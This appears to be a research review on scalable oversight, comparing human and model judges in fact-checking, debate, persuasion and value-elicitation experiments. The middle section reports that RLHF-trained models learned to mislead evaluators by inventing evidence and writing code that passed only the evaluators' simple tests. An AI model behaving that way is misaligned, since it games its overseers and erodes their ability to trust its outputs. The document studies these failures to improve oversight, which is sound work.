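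On the full set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 Prolific participants, who were not chosen for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7% for the same wave). Even the majority verdict was less accurate than the AI, so these averages give no reason to consult people.

The AI was more accurate than the human raters overall, but not on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those, it got 60.5% right, while the raters' majority vote got 71.3% right. The team therefore used the majority vote for those sentences and kept the AI's rating for the rest. This raised accuracy by about 11 points on roughly 15% of the data, or 1.6 points overall, to 89.3%. The overall gain is small but statistically significant (p = 0.012). It is probably slightly overstated,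 because the team chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which it measured the result.

The AI rater here is a model judge, so this experiment directly shows how a model performs in that role. The model was more accurate than people on average but less accurate on a group of items that could be identified by its disagreement with itself. A team that looked only at average accuracy would have missed this. The method depends on confidence scores that track accuracy, as these did fairly well.

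### Verdicts mislead more than quotations

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found hardest. It was less accurate than people were on those, so its advice might well do harm. They divided their participants into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others each saw a different part of the AI's output, such as the search results, the selected quotations, the reasoning, the verdict or the confidence score. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the other two in its row.

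| What people saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They improved people's ratings where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did much worse than they would have alone. Comparing people with and without the assistant is a strict test of over-reliance, because it counts only the additional mistakes they make with it.

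A verdict gives people a conclusion they can adopt without working it out, and the reasoning gives them grounds for adopting it. With quotations alone, they have to reach a conclusion themselves. A quotation may also be accurate and useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The results fit this explanation, though the experiment did not test it directly. A verdict alone did not cause a statistically clear drop, but a verdict with a confidence score did (p = 0.042), and so did a verdict with reasoning, with or without the score.

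People followed the wrong verdicts even though every one of these 280 sentences had a low confidence score and the team had explained what the score meant. Carelessness does not seem to fully explain this, since every form of assistance made people spend longer on each sentence than they did without it. The team also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but people who saw the reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much.

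The way the team chose the text may have made the problem worse. Of the runs that reached the majority verdict, the team showed participants the one that scored highest on a reward model it had trained on human preferences between fact-checks. So when the verdict was wrong, participants read the argument for it that people would probably like best.

One group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't, as in a one-round debate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but their accuracy was 65%, statistically no different from accuracy without help. Jain and colleagues note that their model had no training in arguing both sides, and that the display contained twice as much text as any other, so people may have stopped reading it.

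### When practice changes the result

To get enough ratings per sentence for a majority verdict, the team ran the version with search results and quotations again, this time with 264 people. The human majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's ratings of the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, the study's best result, compared with 89.3% when people had no assistance. But the new run was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first wave, when nobody had practised.

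By the third wave, many of the raters had worked on this task or similar ones, and their individual accuracy without assistance on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's ratings gave 90.3% accuracy without assistance and 90.5% with the quotations, so the benefit of the quotations had almost disappeared. On the uncertain sentences, the full display with verdict and confidence now clearly lowered people's accuracy, from 74.1% without it to 70.0% with it (p = 0.004).

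So practice, as well as the quotations, probably contributed to the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. It's impossible to say exactly how much each contributed, because the waves also differed in how many ratings each sentence received, and some of the weaker raters may have dropped out. For anyone designing an oversight protocol, the reversal matters more than the exact split. The quotations would have seemed worth using in a trial with newcomers, but would have shown no benefit in a trial with the same pool a few months later.

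A trial with a model judge could not have revealed this change, because a fixed model doesn't get better at a task by repeating it. Such a trial might also have underestimated how much the quotations helped people, because a judge from the same family as the assistant would probably draw the same wrong conclusions from the same web pages.

### Training a system on human approval

In the experiments so far, the AI systems were not trained to get past the people checking them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when training rewards a system for output that people would approve. The team, which included Akbir Khan and Ethan Perez from the debate study with the science fiction stories, used that study's collection of reading-comprehension questions and a set of difficult programming problems.

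The team trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and compared people's verdicts on the models' output before and after training. The reward never came directly from a person. For the reading questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts from the debate study and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. The team observed that people checking a program wrote only two or three simple tests, so it rewarded a model when its program passed the two easiest tests available.

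Thirty-five freelancers then judged answers to the reading questions, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests. The evaluators did not know whether the output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
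|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts from the debate study | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved the output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was hardly more often correct. They also became worse at telling correct output from incorrect output. In the first row, their error rate passed 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

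The trained system learned to make more consistent cases for wrong answers and to invent evidence that people found convincing, whereas the untrained one had often contradicted itself or quoted something irrelevant. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which the programs passed while failing others. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained system's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the mistakes. In each of the three comparisons, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes with the trained system, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. When the team rewarded correct answers instead of likely approval, the resulting system misled people much less often when it was wrong.

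The size of the effect is specific to the experiment's setting. The models had about seven billion parameters and date from 2023, so their abilities are a poor guide to those of current systems. Evaluators had three minutes for passages of roughly 3,700 words, which take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so they could not tell how much more time or skill would have helped. A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reports that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, selective truths, vague wording and unverified claims became more common in a simulated marketplace. It counted misleading language but did not measure how often evaluators were fooled, so it supports the proposed mechanism without repeating the experiment.

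The same outputs did, in a sense, mislead a model judge. A reward model is a kind of model judge, and training that raised the score it gave also raised approval among people who had played no part in the training. A judge trained on human verdicts can evidently inherit some human weaknesses. A general-purpose model that had the whole passage could check an invented quotation against the text in seconds, or run dozens of tests on a program, so an experiment that used it in place of people might have found no problem. Having a researcher read a few outputs, the usual safeguard, is no better, because the researcher is also a person with limited time.

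### Which of these errors can a model judge make?

Because of how it works, a model judge does not reproduce two causes of human error, limited time and change with practice. A model takes in a 3,700-word passage at once and doesn't tire. Giving it only a fifth of the text would not reproduce skimming, because a person who skims chooses what to look at and may miss the sentence that matters. A model with fixed weights also gives its hundredth verdict in the same way as its first, unless earlier examples stay in its prompt. Retraining the model between rounds creates a new judge, which may not improve the way a person does.

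People and the models that stand in for them both lack knowledge, but they have different gaps. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 answered 75% of the law, medicine and Lojban questions correctly, which is more than people managed after discussing them with it, so as the judge it would have started above the level the human participants reached at the end. A team can pick a weaker model whose average score matches people's, but that model may fail on questions people find easy and pass ones they find hard. It also has only one set of gaps, while the scores of the ten unaided researchers ranged from chance to 90%.

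A model judge can defer too much, as GPT-4-Turbo did with consultants in the debate study, but people and models may defer for different reasons. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the AI was usually right, and those people had little knowledge with which to check it. Jain and colleagues warned theirs that the assistant could make mistakes, but people who saw its reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much. A model's response depends on its prompt and on habits from its training. A person and a model can therefore accept the same share of wrong answers but react differently when researchers hide the verdict and show only the quotations.

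Prior belief is the other cause they may share. Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that found confirmation bias in language models, so switching to a model judge does not remove the bias, but it does make it easier to control. A script can leave the system's answer out of the judge's prompt, though a closely related model may still arrive at the same answer. A script cannot remove the expectations people bring with them. Someone whose employer asks them to check whether its new model is trustworthy probably already believes the model is very capable, and can often guess its answers about itself.

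## Can a model be made to err as people do?

A model judge whose mistakes differ from people's might be altered to make the mistakes that people make. If that worked, a team could study human error at the price and speed of running a model. Researchers have tried three methods: adding noise or bias to a model's verdicts, telling the model in its prompt what sort of person to be, and training it on verdicts that people have given. Each method produces a simulated participant, which should get the same questions wrong as people do, whereas developers normally want a judge to be as accurate as possible.

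### Adding noise or bias

The simplest method is to reverse some of the model's verdicts at random. If a judge is right with probability a on questions with two answers, and a script reverses a share f of its verdicts, its accuracy becomes

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = f + (1 − 2f)a.

Reversing a random fraction f of a model judge's verdicts shrinks the difference between two protocols to (1 − 2f) times its former size, but their order stays the same as long as f is below one half. Random noise therefore can't correct a model judge that ranks two protocols the wrong way round. It can also make a poor simulator look good. In the debate study with the science fiction stories, model judges scored 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy. Reversing a quarter of their verdicts would lower these scores to 63% and 52%, an 11-point lead for debate, close to the 10-point lead among people. But people scored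 88% and 78%, so the noisy judge would be about 25 points too low under both protocols.

Noise matters more when a team uses the verdicts to train a system. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator for comparing methods of training language models on human preferences. In the human version, crowdworkers read two replies to an instruction and choose the better one. The simulator replaced them with 13 simulated annotators, made by querying several language models with prompts that differed in format, worked examples and number of comparisons. During training, it also reversed 25% of the verdicts.

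A single GPT-4 prompt would have been simpler, and it did better on the usual measure, agreement with human annotators. It matched the majority of three human annotators 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the pool of 13 (without the reversals) and 66% for another human annotator. But it was too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others, and found a rate of 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool and only 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt.

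This consistency hid *over-optimisation*, in which a system trained to please a reward model starts to exploit that model's mistakes. Its reward keeps rising, but after a point people like its replies less. The team saw this decline with human feedback and with the noisy pool, but not with the single GPT-4 prompt. Someone using only that prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. The team attributes the decline to inconsistent annotations, which produce a worse reward model with more mistakes to exploit. Over-optimisation was strongest when the 13 annotators and the random reversals were combined, which supports this explanation, though the reversals alone also seemed to produce it.

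To check the simulator's rankings, the team trained models with several methods on simulated preferences and scored them with simulated annotators. It then repeated most of this with human preferences and scores. Across the ten systems with published figures, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. Four of the ten were existing models that differed so much in quality that they were easy to rank. Among the six that the team had trained, the correlation was 0.94, because one neighbouring pair had swapped places. ChatGPT also scored well ahead of the best trained model in the simulator, by 61% to 47%, but people slightly preferred the trained model.

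The claimed cost saving is 50-fold in the abstract, 45-fold in the introduction, and 25-fold where the paper compares human annotators with the noise-free pool ($300 against $12 for 1,000 comparisons). All three are large, but the simulator's usefulness depends on the task, since the noisy pool best reproduced human feedback for research but was the worst choice for building a product. A model trained on the noisy pool's preferences did no better with people than the model it started from (43% against 44%), while training on the single GPT-4 prompt reached 50% and training on human preferences reached 55%.

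These results also come from an easy setting for a simulator. The instructions were short and simple, and the team kept only crowdworkers who agreed with its own choices on more than 70% of a qualification test. The simulated annotators were also much more capable than the seven-billion-parameter models they were judging. In scalable oversight, the judge is less capable than the model being judged, so a simulator has to imitate someone who can't follow everything they are shown.

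A script can also add bias by placing extra errors where people are known to make them, for example by tilting verdicts towards the answer that comes with more reasoning. To do this, the team must already know the bias and its size. Inducing a broader human tendency is harder. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tried to give models emotion-driven biases in their decisions by priming them through the prompt or steering their internal representations. Priming produced strong shifts. Steering came closer to the patterns that psychologists expect, such as risk aversion that still responds to the expected payoff, but its effects were smaller and less reliable.

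### Giving the model a persona

A persona is a description of a person, included in the prompt so that the model answers as that person would. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested personas in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by recruiting human judges and then building model judges to match them.

The team surveyed 650 Americans and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work. The judges decided whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The ground truth came from scientific articles. Each judge gave an answer, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. Judges could ask questions during the rounds, and the AI systems could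 cite web sources for either side, including misinformation. As in the earlier studies, the consultant was right half the time.

| Human judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate led by 10 points overall (p < 0.01). Its lead was 15 points among mainstream judges and just under 5 among sceptics, where it could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The data don't establish that debate's lead differs between the two groups (p = 0.13).

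The 10-point lead probably overstates debate's advantage over consultancy. All 68 judges did consultancies first, which gave them practice, and the team then picked 51 for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 were only slightly more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before the consultancies, which suggests that they knew little more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. In the final version of the study, Rahman and colleagues added human judgements of claims about climate change, and debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

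For the second study, the team gave GPT-4o personas based on the human judges' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. In one version the debaters also knew the persona and could adapt to it, and in the other they did not. The table gives the results for the COVID-19 claims. Since every question has two answers, guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate | Agreement with people, debate | Agreement with people, consultancy |
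|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1% | | |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o with persona | 77.3% (debaters unaware), 78.5% (aware) | 66.1% | 64.7% |

After debates, the persona made the model less like people. The plain model was almost exactly as accurate as people, and the persona raised its accuracy by about 8 or 9 points without increasing its agreement with them. Two judges who are often right will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. If their accuracies are p and q, they will agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 58% for people and the plain model and 61% for people and the personas. The plain model agreed with people about 10 points more than this, and the personas only about 5 points more. The comparison is rough, because the team measured agreement in a separate rerun, but it gives no sign that the personas shared more of people's mistakes.

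Personas did help after consultancies, raising agreement from no better than guessing to 65%. Part of this gain may have come from the team assigning each judge claims that resembled survey questions the judge had answered. A prompt stating that someone thinks masks are useless is a strong hint about how that person will rate a claim about masks. The hint is useful for prediction, but it is little evidence of how the person responds to an argument.

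Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy as a sign that persona judges could help supervise frontier models. The accuracy is welcome for supervision, but a judge that scores 8 points higher than people fails as a substitute for them in an experiment about people.

### Too rational and too much alike

Personas may fail partly because language models misrepresent how people decide. Psychologists often study decisions using gambles. The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability, so a 60% chance of $10 is worth $6. On a simple definition of rationality, a rational player always takes the option with the higher expected value, but people often don't.

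In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, each a choice between gambles that at least 15 people had already faced. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step first, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. The correlation between the predictions and the real choices was 0.61. Telling the model to choose as a participant instead of predicting one gave similar results, as did adding demographic profiles to the prompt.

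Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' choices became noisier but no more like people's. GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.48, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Oddly, when the team asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers came closer to people's actual choices.

The simulated participants also barely differed from one another. On a sample of 1,000 problems, the models that reasoned step by step gave the same answer every time, even at a setting meant to produce variety. Real participants split on many of these problems. A simulated crowd like this makes a sample look far larger than it is. If the errors of N participants have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as informative as that of

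N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent participants. With 100 simulated participants and a correlation of 0.94, the level that repeated votes from the Qwen3 judges exceeded in the study by Yang and colleagues, the result is 1.06. The experiment has in effect asked one participant.

These faults are hard to notice by reading the output. In another test, Liu and colleagues compared what people and models infer about someone's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, because people, like the model, assume that others act rationally. A simulated participant can therefore seem believable to a researcher and still choose differently from real participants.

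The models in that study date from 2024, and the evidence on whether newer ones behave like people is mixed. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reviews work that found human-like risk aversion and loss aversion in GPT-3. However, *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found GPT-4o almost neutral towards risk, and *Sparks of Rationality* found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Rationality Check!* (2025), which gave models questionnaires from psychology and economics, reports that groups of models are more cooperative and more homogeneous than human groups. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted the same behavioural model to people and to language models, and found that most of the language models resembled people in their attitudes to risk and their weighting of probabilities.

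Findings from Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) may help explain this. Across several model families, larger and more advanced models became more human-like in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Deciding whether a claim is true is a belief task. If the pattern extends to judging debates, which none of these studies tested, better models will simulate human judges less accurately unless researchers change them.

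### Training on human verdicts

In training, the team shows a model many cases together with the verdicts people gave, and adjusts it until its verdicts match, which avoids relying on the model's own idea of people. This has worked for gambles. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Binz and Schulz, who fine-tuned a language model on the same collection of human choices and predicted them about as well as purpose-built machine-learning models. The team has to train on people's verdicts because training on the correct answers would make the model more accurate but probably less like a human judge.

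Judging arguments is more complex than choosing a gamble, and there is less public evidence about it. One example is the reward model that Wen and colleagues trained on human verdicts. What it learned also applied to people outside its training data.

Google DeepMind's safety team set out to train models to judge debates as people would, including making similar mistakes. After studying debate on nine tasks without human judges, the team thought that the debaters' arguments were quite good but that the models were poor at judging them. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that the team was training its model judges "to be better proxies of human judges". The team then planned to train the debaters and check whether the study's disappointing results went away. The trained judges were a way to try ideas faster, and the team still expected to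 use human judges when aligning a real system.

Nearly two years later, there is no public result. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that most of the effort in this area goes into empirical work on debate, which the team has not yet published. Companies leave research unpublished for many reasons, so the lack of a publication is not evidence that the attempt failed. But other teams can't cite unpublished research as evidence that the method works.

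### Known errors and new ones

Whichever method a team uses, it can confirm that its simulator resembles people only by comparing it with human data, which record errors people have already made. Suppose the team adjusts a simulator until it matches people under debate and consultancy, then uses it to test a third protocol. The result holds for people only if the simulator also matches them under that protocol, which the first two comparisons can't show.

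A simulator can still be useful for repeat studies of errors that somebody has already measured in people. If people are known to accept wrong verdicts when an assistant adds its reasoning, a simulator that reproduces the effect could screen twenty versions of a display and leave two for people to try. It could also check whether a small change to a prompt has brought back an old problem.

Discovering a human error is different from reproducing a known one. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people were much worse at spotting the AI's mistakes once they saw its reasoning and verdict. A simulator trained only on ratings people made without seeing either would have had no examples of how people react to a verdict. Any drop it predicted in their ability to spot mistakes would have come from the underlying model's tendencies or from an assumption the team had built in.

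New kinds of persuasion are harder still to simulate, because a debater in training searches for whatever works on its judge. Some arguments will fool the simulator but not people, which makes the protocol look worse than it is. The more dangerous arguments are those that would fool people but not the simulator. They earn no reward, so the debater never learns to make them, and the protocol looks safe because the simulator lacks the weakness that a real debater would exploit.

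The best reply is that simulators can generalise, because human errors may have a few underlying causes, and a simulator that captures a cause should reproduce the resulting errors in new tasks. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic* provides some support. It reports that a model trained on artificial arithmetic problems produced internal representations that predicted human choices, both between gambles and between sooner and later rewards, better than many established behavioural models. AlpacaFarm, which is closer to alignment work, matched its simulated annotators to people on single comparisons, and they also came close to the human ranking of whole training methods. Defenders of simulators can add that studies with people extrapolate too, since today's participants judge today's debaters, not future ones.

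These arguments have some force, but the rankings in AlpacaFarm may have carried over from simulated annotators to people partly because the systems exploited a weakness that both kinds of judge shared. Training made replies much longer (one method lengthened them from 278 to 570 characters), and both people and simulated annotators preferred longer replies. Rahman and colleagues had less success with personas, which brought the model 12 points closer to people in consultancies but no closer in debates, on the same topic and with the same participants.

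In a fair test, the team would fit the simulator to human verdicts under some protocols and then freeze it. Before recruiting participants, they would record its predictions for a protocol, a task and a set of debaters it has not seen. At least one debater should use arguments that other people picked as the most convincing, because arguments picked by the simulator can't expose its blind spots. To succeed, the simulator would have to predict both the differences between protocols and the questions people get wrong better than the unadjusted model does. It would have to do this several times, because a useless simulator has an even chance of ordering two protocols correctly, but only a 1 in 32 chance of getting five separate comparisons right.

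A cheaper version could start from existing data, such as those from the ten groups of participants in the study by Jain and colleagues. A team with the individual ratings could fit a simulator to nine of the groups, predict the tenth, and repeat this for each group. The display with reasoning and a verdict would be the most informative test, because the simulator would have to predict both the gain when the AI was right and the much larger number of mistakes when it was wrong.

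## Which oversight questions cannot be settled without people?

Simulators are a poor guide to human errors that nobody has measured, so before designing an experiment, a team has to work out whether a model judge could answer its question. It can usually decide this by asking four questions about the claim it hopes to make.

### A test of four questions

If an experiment's conclusion will say what people believe, notice, do or accept, the experiment has to measure people, and a model's output is at best a forecast of the result. A team can often narrow its claim so that it is no longer about people. For example, the claim "This prompt makes this judge model more accurate" can be tested without human participants, and it is a good finding as long as nobody later quotes it as a finding about people.

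The bridging premise, that a result from model judges carries over to people, is weakest when the method under test could change the evaluator's errors. If two methods leave those errors unchanged, comparing them with a model judge is fairly safe, because the errors affect both equally. The comparison is less safe when a method trains a system to win approval. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

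An oversight question cannot be settled without people when the right answer depends on what they would endorse. Researchers have to ask them, even if a model then applies their answers to thousands of further cases. If the right answer is independent of human opinion and the team has a proof or an answer key, it can use that to score any judge, human or not.

A result from a model judge is provisional if a person will be the evaluator in deployment. The team can test the evaluator directly, without human participants, if it will be a model.

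A claim about human behaviour always needs human participants. For other claims, people have to confirm the result if a person will be the evaluator and the method could change the errors that person makes. People also have to supply the standard of correctness when there is no independent ground truth. Researchers can settle the remaining questions with a model judge, and these make up a large share of everyday research.

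| What the team wants to know | Human behaviour in the claim? | Could the method change the evaluator's errors? | Independent ground truth? | Person in deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two debate prompts works better on mathematics | No | Probably not | Yes | Perhaps |
| Whether trained debaters mislead people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a reviewer can understand an explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the team plants errors | Yes |
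| Whether an assistant makes users dependent | Yes | Yes | Yes, for skills that can be scored | Yes, the user |
| Whether people accept a set of rules for an AI system | Yes | Yes, through how the rules are presented | No | Yes |

The mathematics case is the only one of the five that a model judge can settle. The team knows the answers, and two similar prompts are unlikely to fool people and models in different ways. A model judge would no longer be enough if one prompt asked for terse steps and the other for vivid, confident prose, because people and models may well respond differently to confidence. If mathematicians were going to read the debates, the team would then need some of them to judge both versions.

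Finding out whether trained debaters mislead people requires human participants, even though each debate has a known right answer. Training can change how often people are misled, as Wen and colleagues found with systems trained for approval. Knowing the right answers does make the human study easier to run, because the team can count participants' mistakes without asking for anyone's opinion.

### Outcomes that exist only in people

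Some experiments measure something a person does that has no equivalent in a model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave people a £1 bonus and asked how much of it they wanted to donate to Save the Children. Each participant first had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or an AI system that chatted about a neutral topic. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023, and the researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour.

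Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

A model told to play a donor can name a sum, but it doesn't give up any money. Asking real people about their attitudes might not have been enough either, because earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that an AI system's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. The stakes here were low, though, and someone who gives away part of a £1 survey bonus may be much harder to persuade when the money is a month's rent.

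The other three experiments measured how far a conversation shifted people's views on British policy questions. The AI systems beat every group of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. Their advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When the team limited the systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

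Hackenburg and colleagues also used models to extract factual claims from the conversations and check them against the web, a task that has ground truth. Comparing these checks with people's responses showed that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which is the most important result for oversight. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A model judge with a search engine could have found the false claims, but learning that people hardly noticed them required human participants.

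These participants were not trying to supervise anything, and a reviewer told to look for errors would presumably catch more. Still, the result suggests that a debater could learn to mislead people by making claims faster than they can question them. The limits on message length in most debate protocols would then matter more than a test with a model judge would show.

### Explanations that a reviewer can use

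A developer might want to know whether a reviewer can understand a system's explanation of its own code. Asking reviewers whether they understood is unreliable. In the persuasion experiments, the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Asking a model judge to rate the explanation's clarity is even less reliable, since a model can follow text that a tired person can't.

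Understanding is better defined by what the explanation lets the reviewer do. The team plants errors in some of the code and gives half of the reviewers the explanation. It then compares how many errors each group finds and how often each group rejects sound code. Both figures are necessary. In one disinformation study that Jain and colleagues review, written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. In other studies, explanations that argued both sides reduced over-reliance but made people ignore more of the good advice.

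A small trial from 2019 shows why the judge has to be a real person. Two people who knew theoretical computer science debated whether two classes of computational problem, P and BPP, are probably equal, with a layperson as judge. The judge misunderstood the question and so believed the debater who was lying. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding and never corrected it. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. A model that could already define P and BPP would not have made this mistake, and the debate would have looked clear enough.

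### Dependence takes time

A model can read ten thousand conversations and count how often an assistant flatters its users or discourages them from asking anyone else. Those counts measure the assistant's behavior but not whether users become dependent on it. Dependence would show up in what users do afterwards, such as writing or deciding less well on their own, or continuing to turn to the assistant when they have a better source of help.

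To find out whether an assistant makes people dependent on it, a team would have to randomly assign people to a flattering version, an otherwise identical plain version, or no assistant. After several weeks, the team would take the assistant away and measure what people do without it. Comparing heavy users with light ones wouldn't answer the question, because people who were already lonely or struggling may use an assistant more. Simulated participants wouldn't work either, because they have no skills that fade from disuse and no friends they have stopped calling. Any decline they reported would come from descriptions of dependence in their training data.

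How long a study follows its participants matters as much as whether they are real people. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. These follow-ups measured the effects of only a handful of conversations. Dependence would come from repeated use, and the team says the effect of repeated conversations still needs to be tested. A study that stopped after one session could therefore overstate effects that fade and miss those that build up.

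### Must people be asked about their own values?

Whether people accept a set of rules for an AI system is the one case in the table with no independent ground truth. The argument that people must be asked goes as follows:

1. A value is a human value only if people hold it, and an AI system acts in line with human values only if people would find its actions acceptable.
2. Evidence about whether an action is in line with human values is therefore evidence about people.
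3. People's values change, and AI systems will create situations that nobody has judged before, so records of past judgments cannot settle every new case.
4. People must therefore keep giving their judgment.

The opening premise is close to a definition, but it doesn't imply that people's first answer on a questionnaire is correct. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with differences between groups taken into account. People's answers also change with how a question is worded or the order in which they hear the arguments. A model trained on many such answers might predict someone's considered view better than that person's own hasty reply does.

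The main objection to the last step is that a sufficiently good model could predict the decisions of a committee that settles such matters by reviewing the AI system's proposals, since the committee is part of the physical world. If the prediction is accurate, holding the meeting adds nothing. It may even do harm, because the system could manipulate the committee's members. The worry about manipulation is reasonable, because in the persuasion experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

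The objection holds only if the model's predictions are accurate, and the only way to check that is to compare them with what real committees decide. A team could record the predictions, convene committees that have not seen them, and count how often the two disagree. People would then need to decide only a sample of cases, which would save a great deal of effort but still require human participants.

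People also need to review the proposals that an AI system intends to act on, because a random sample of everything it drafts would make a model that predicts human decisions look more reliable than it is on those proposals. In an invented example, a model predicts a committee's decisions correctly for 95% of proposals. The AI system drafts 1,000 proposals, of which the committee would accept 100 and reject 900. The model correctly approves 95 of the acceptable proposals and wrongly approves 45 of the others, so nearly a third of the 140 it approves are unacceptable. That share will rise if the system also learns to draft proposals that the model will approve.

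"Accept" can also mean actually giving agreement, which a prediction cannot replace. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still doesn't have the patient's consent. Much of the dispute comes from treating people's agreement and information about what they think as the same thing. Asking people is part of what makes the rules acceptable if the rules need their agreement to be legitimate, but a well-checked prediction can supply most of what the team needs if it needs only the information.

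A team testing a set of rules should show people decisions the rules would lead to, because agreement with a general principle often disappears once people see a particular case. Someone other than the AI system should present the rules. The team should keep results for different groups separate, because an average approval of 70% may hide a group that rejects the rules almost unanimously. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, count "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Irving and Askell expected some disagreements to survive any amount of reflection. They suggested that a system facing such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or hand the question back to people.

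### People playing the AI systems

The four questions help only when a team already suspects what might go wrong. Irving and Askell wanted human experiments partly to discover what might. They described debate as an amplifier. It will help judges reach better answers than they could alone if they can follow a good argument and give up a bias once someone points it out. But if they welcome any argument that flatters a bias, debate will make them more biased, because the debaters will learn to supply such arguments. If so, debate may work only when judges are above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew which side of it people fall on. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition, and it may differ between questions.

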